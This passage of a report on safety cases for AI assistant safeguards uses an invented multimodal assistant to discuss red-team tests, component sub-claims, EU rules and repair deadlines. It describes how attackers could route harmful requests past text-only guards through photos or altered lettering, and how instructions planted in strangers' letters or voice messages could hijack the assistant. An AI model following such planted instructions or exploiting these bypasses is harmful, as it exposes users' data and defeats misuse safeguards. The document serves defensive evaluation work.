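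The argument depends on the claim that the safeguards in the test are "a conservative proxy" for those in use, meaning that the test does not make the safeguards in use look stronger than they are. Clymer's team allows one difference, in how often the developer patches weaknesses. During the test, the developer patches them after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, but patches the live system only every 24 hours. The extra patching would normally make the safeguards look too strong, but the team accepts it because, in their example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day.

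Now suppose that the red team typed every request, but the product also accepts photos and voice messages. The live system includes text recognition and a transcriber that the test didn't cover, and nobody has argued that this difference is harmless. If a photo gets all 20 requests past the safeguards after one day of work, the attempt takes 5 days instead of 34. The added harm could then approach the £9 million of the unguarded assistant, although the estimate from the test would still be £0.5 million.

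This could easily happen with a guard that reads only text, as it did in the tests by Zhang's team.

The example's rules let the red team submit any input, including photos and recordings, but a team that specializes in typed requests may never try them. The safety case should therefore report the hours spent on each type of input. The testers also need to use the actual product. Sending images straight to the model's programming interface skips the phone app's photo library, and clean studio recordings don't show how the system handles a compressed phone call.

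The set of requests can also be incomplete. Some harmful requests make sense only with a picture, such as a question about an object that the text never names. A set of written requests would not cover these, even if the red team read the whole set aloud.

### The argument for Ruth's assistant

From here on, all figures for Ruth's assistant are invented. The argument covers build 118, with the protections from the previous section. Four types of input can carry content from strangers: photos, scanned letters, voice messages and calendar invitations.

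Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can make a very strong claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more. No test can establish that content from strangers cannot make the assistant act against its user. The developer therefore narrows the claim to actions that software can block, and says that content from strangers cannot make the assistant email a new recipient or add an action that Ruth did not request. The limit on new recipients does not cover private data sent to a saved contact, so the developer lists that as an open risk.

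The misuse claim is still that the assistant does not materially help anyone cause large-scale harm. A harmful request succeeds only if it reaches the main model, the model gives a useful answer, and that answer reaches the user. The two guards and the main model can each prevent this, and the other components must not let requests or answers bypass them.

| Component | Sub-claim for misuse | Evidence required | Strongest defeater | Remaining doubt |
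|---|---|---|---|---|
| File router | Text from every file goes through the input guard | Logs for 5,000 files, with each handler switched off in turn | An overloaded handler triggers a route that skips the guard | Some routes may appear only under rare conditions |
| Photo library | Text recognition and the main model receive the same copy | Matching hashes for 2,000 photos | The model provider resizes the photo again | The provider's resizing version is unknown |
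| Text recognition | It loses fewer than 2% of written harmful requests | At most 4 losses on 600 test pages | An attacker alters the lettering so that only the main model can read it | The 2% does not apply to attackers |
| Transcriber | The guard and the main model receive the same transcript | Matching hashes for 2,000 messages | A fallback path sends the recording to the main model | Both may receive the same wrong words |
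| Input guard | It misses fewer than 10% of harmful requests in text | At most 45 misses in 600 requests | An attacker finds wording that it does not recognise | A photo without words gives it nothing to check |
| Main model | It refuses harmful requests in every input type | No useful answer in 40 hours of attacks with both guards off | The provider changes the model | A longer or more skilled attack may succeed |
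| Output guard | It misses fewer than 10% of harmful replies | At most 45 misses in 600 replies | It misses the same subjects as the input guard | Its version is unknown, so the result may be out of date |

The table shows that the misuse claim for photos without words depends entirely on the main model and the output guard. This is a weakness because the provider can change both. The developer could ask the provider for versions that won't change, add an image guard or stop accepting photos.

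| Component | Sub-claim for hijacking | Evidence required | Strongest defeater | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File router | It labels all strangers' content as untrusted | Correct labels on 5,000 test files | Ruth forwards a stranger's letter, and the system treats it as her own words | Some documents mix her words with a stranger's |
| Photo library | Ruth's preview shows the main model's copy | Matching hashes for 2,000 photos | Text appears when the provider resizes the photo again | Ruth may not look at the preview |
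| Text recognition | The assistant acts on fewer than 1 in 200 misread letters without asking Ruth | No failures on 600 misread letters | Both recognition programs make the same mistake | An attacker may be able to cause matching mistakes |
| Transcriber | A voice message leads to a draft at most | No emails from 300 transcripts with planted instructions | Ruth also speaks her requests, so a voice on television may count as hers | Ruth may approve a wrong draft |
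| Main model | Strangers' content cannot add an action to the plan | No added action from 200 planted instructions per input type | Text loses its untrusted label between the reading model and the planning model | False details can enter an action that Ruth requested |
| Email and calendar connector | The mail server rejects new recipients without Ruth's tap | 1,000 forced attempts, all rejected | The assistant can add a stranger to the saved contacts | Ruth may tap out of habit |

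The hijacking argument does not rely on the input guard. The guard may catch some planted instructions, but the separation of planning from reading has to work even when the guard misses them.

Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the seven misuse sub-claims and wants to know how confident to be in the whole argument. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all seven sub-claims are true is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Without assuming independence, the reviewer can add the seven 5% doubts and conclude that the chance is at least 65%.

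Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a fragment of a cyber-misuse case that also had seven parts. To reach 95% confidence overall, they needed 99.3% in each part, which they expect would be very hard to justify, especially for judgements about the future. They also found that trying to estimate these numbers can improve a safety case even when the numbers are doubtful.

The calculation is too pessimistic for parts that back each other up. If the input guard's sub-claim is false, the main model may still refuse the request. The developer could use the percentages to find the sub-claims that need more work, instead of presenting a single figure for the whole case.

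### Does testing the whole system already cover the components?

Some developers would prefer to skip the component sub-claims and have a red team attack the finished product. This has clear advantages because real attackers face the whole system, where one component may stop another's error before it does harm. Some faults, like the extra refusals in the seven-safeguard study, also appear only when components work together. Separate sub-claims take work to write, and any of them can be wrong.

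Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal to divide the safety case for an advanced model into parts, such as a "pretraining safety case". They argue that the parts are related and that the strength of a safety case is that it evaluates the system as a whole.

The best argument for sub-claims about components is that a red team can try only a small share of the possible paths. Four input types, three languages, two apps and two routes (normal and fallback) make 48 combinations. A red team with 40 hours could spend 50 minutes on each, but would probably spend most of its time on the few that look promising. It can also miss a guard that blocks nothing if the main model is cautious, as Zhang's tests showed.

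Components also change. Lee and colleagues note that applications often depend on models that another company can update outside the application owner's control, so the owner can't assume that the tested configuration stays fixed. If Supplier B replaces the transcriber, Ruth's developer can use a list of sub-claims to identify what to test again, but can't work that out from last month's successful attack test.

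The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leaves room for both approaches. It recommends that developers:

1. state what the safeguards must achieve, against whom and under which assumptions
2. list the safeguards they plan to use
3. document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, and have third parties gather or assess it
4. plan regular reassessments
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough

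For the third step, the AI Security Institute accepts attacks on all safeguards together or on individual components. Its later post, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, says that testing all safeguards at once is often difficult in practice and describes how to test them separately and combine the results. The combined figure is reliable only if the developer knows how far the components' failures overlap.

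Feakins and colleagues also give some support for component sub-claims, since they say traditional safety cases sometimes include both system-level and component-level analyses. They object to dividing a case into separate cases for stages of a model's development, but this objection applies less strongly to component sub-claims inside one case for the whole assistant.

Their main criticism is that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on tests shortly before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Ruth's safety case should therefore record why the developer lets voice messages lead only to drafts, and which alternatives it rejected. Anyone who later proposes removing that limit will then know which claim depends on it.

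Neither side has data showing which approach prevents more accidents. For a product with one input type and fixed component versions, tests of the whole system could provide most of the evidence. Ruth's assistant has many routes and suppliers who can change their parts, so its developer needs both kinds of evidence in one safety case.

### What the law and company documents require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking for a component list. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out commitments for companies that sign it and whose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risk from the most capable models. The safety chapter applies to the makers of these models, not to the maker of a product like Ruth's assistant. Signatories promise to:

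- evaluate the model in the modalities, such as text or images, that matter for the risk
- make safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks
- state the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold
- describe how software components feed into each other, as far as they know, if the EU's AI Office asks

The public may see only a summary of the safety reports, and the component description goes to the AI Office. None of these four commitments requires a separate failure rate for a transcriber or a guard model.

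Signing the code also does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the EU AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only harmonised standards can do that. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

Article 15 of the Act covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Developers may use redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must also protect against inputs designed to make the model fail. A faulty transcriber seems to count as a fault within the system, but the Article doesn't require developers to list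 components or test them separately.

These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. As of October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, was finished. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that following such standards counts as meeting the Act's requirements. The unfinished standards may therefore determine how much component testing Article 15 requires in practice. An assistant that sorts post and drafts emails would probably not be high-risk, while one that helps diagnose patients might be.

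Company safety frameworks are usually less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has kept them. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

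The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that xAI's framework mentioned input and output filters only in general terms. Meta's framework listed misuse filtering as one of several examples and did not commit to a fixed set of safeguards. From such statements, Ruth's developer can learn that a filter may exist, but not which inputs it covers.

Vague frameworks also weaken laws that rely on them. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. If a developer's framework contains no clear commitment on image screening, it would be hard to show that the developer violated one.

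System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, can contain more detail, but OpenAI's GPT-5 card did not specify whether its biology cascade examined pictures themselves. A customer who needs to know has to ask the company or run a test.

### Which changes require new tests

A change to one component can invalidate evidence about another. A new transcriber may make different mistakes, so the guard's results on the old transcripts no longer apply. The developer should retest the changed component and every later component that uses its output.

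| Change | Tests to repeat before release |
|---|---|
| New image library or resizing setting | Hash comparison, smallest readable print, hidden text, and text recognition on the new copies |
| New text recogniser | Misread letters, agreement with the second program, and the input guard on the new text |
| New transcriber | Lost and invented words, recordings without speech, and the input guard on the new transcripts |
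| New guard, policy or threshold | Miss rate, false refusal rate, and overlap with the other guard |
| New main model | Attacks through every input type with guards on and off, and planted instructions |
| New input type, such as video | A full trace, new sub-claims, and attacks on the whole assistant |

Under the EU code, a signatory that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety justification must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change. Ruth's developer could adopt the same rule for its updates.

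The developer cannot apply the rule to a supplier that makes changes without notice. For those components, it could run 50 fixed recordings and 50 fixed pages through the assistant every night and compare the outputs with earlier ones. This would quickly reveal large changes but could miss small ones. If a new transcriber made a serious error in 2% of messages, 50 representative recordings would have about a 64% chance of revealing at least one such error. The developer therefore also needs to repeat the full tests on a schedule.

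Evidence can become outdated even if no component changes, because attackers learn new methods. The safety case should state a date after which the developer will no longer rely on an attack test. Similarly, the code generally requires signatories to update the safety reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

### Outside reports and repair deadlines

People outside the company may find a weakness first. *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, an article in Infosecurity Magazine, summarises advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute on programmes that invite outsiders to report weaknesses. They recommend a clear scope, an internal review to deal with known weaknesses before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They also warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that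 a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

For Ruth's assistant, the scope should name every input type and include the helper models. A report should contain the build number and the original file, because a screenshot or shrunken copy may not reproduce the fault. If the fault is in Supplier B's transcriber, the developer also needs a security contact at Supplier B, since other customers may have the same problem.

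The one-month repair limit in Clymer's example suits an attack that takes months to prepare. A hijacked assistant could send Ruth's calendar to a stranger in seconds. In that case, the developer has to stop the harm first and repair the fault afterwards. A policy could look like this:

| Finding | Immediate action | Deadline for repair |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's content triggers an action without the required approval | Disable that input type within 1 hour | Before switching it back on |
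| Harmful requests get useful answers through one input type | Disable that input type within 24 hours | Before switching it back on |
| A guard misses more than the safety case allows, but other components stop the requests | Check recent messages the same day | 30 days |
| Text recognition makes more errors than the safety case allows | Ask Ruth before every action based on a letter | 14 days |

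The deadlines also need to account for when evaluators can publish. Under the EU code, a signatory's disclosure policy generally cannot delay an independent evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would greatly increase the risk. If a developer followed this rule and took two months to repair a fault, the details could become public while its users were still exposed.

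Some conditions should disable an input type without waiting for a report:

- The guard and the main model receive different text for the same voice message.
- A supplier has replaced a critical component, and the new version has not passed its tests.
- The logs that would reveal a skipped guard have stopped working.

If the developer disables voice processing, the assistant should still give Ruth the recordings to play. The developer also has to test the switch on every input route. If the switch blocks photos but not PDFs, for example, an attacker can put the same photo in a PDF. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response to new risks before release, and those exercises would be a good time to find such gaps.

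### Questions for a reviewer

- Which build, component versions and input types does the safety case cover, and what happens when one of them changes?
- Can the developer show the exact copy of one photo, letter and voice message that each guard and the main model received?
- How many hours did the red team spend on each input type, and did it use the real app?
- In what ways did the tested system differ from the live one, and could any difference have made the test easier to pass?
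- Which sub-claims rest on a blocked action, and which rest only on a low error rate?
- If a guard stopped working tomorrow, which test or log would show it?
- Where does the argument multiply failure rates, and what evidence supports independence?
- Who outside the development team tried to defeat the argument, and which of their objections remain open?
- Which important facts about a supplier's component are still unknown, and who accepted that risk?
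- Who can disable an input type at night or at the weekend, and when did they last practise it?
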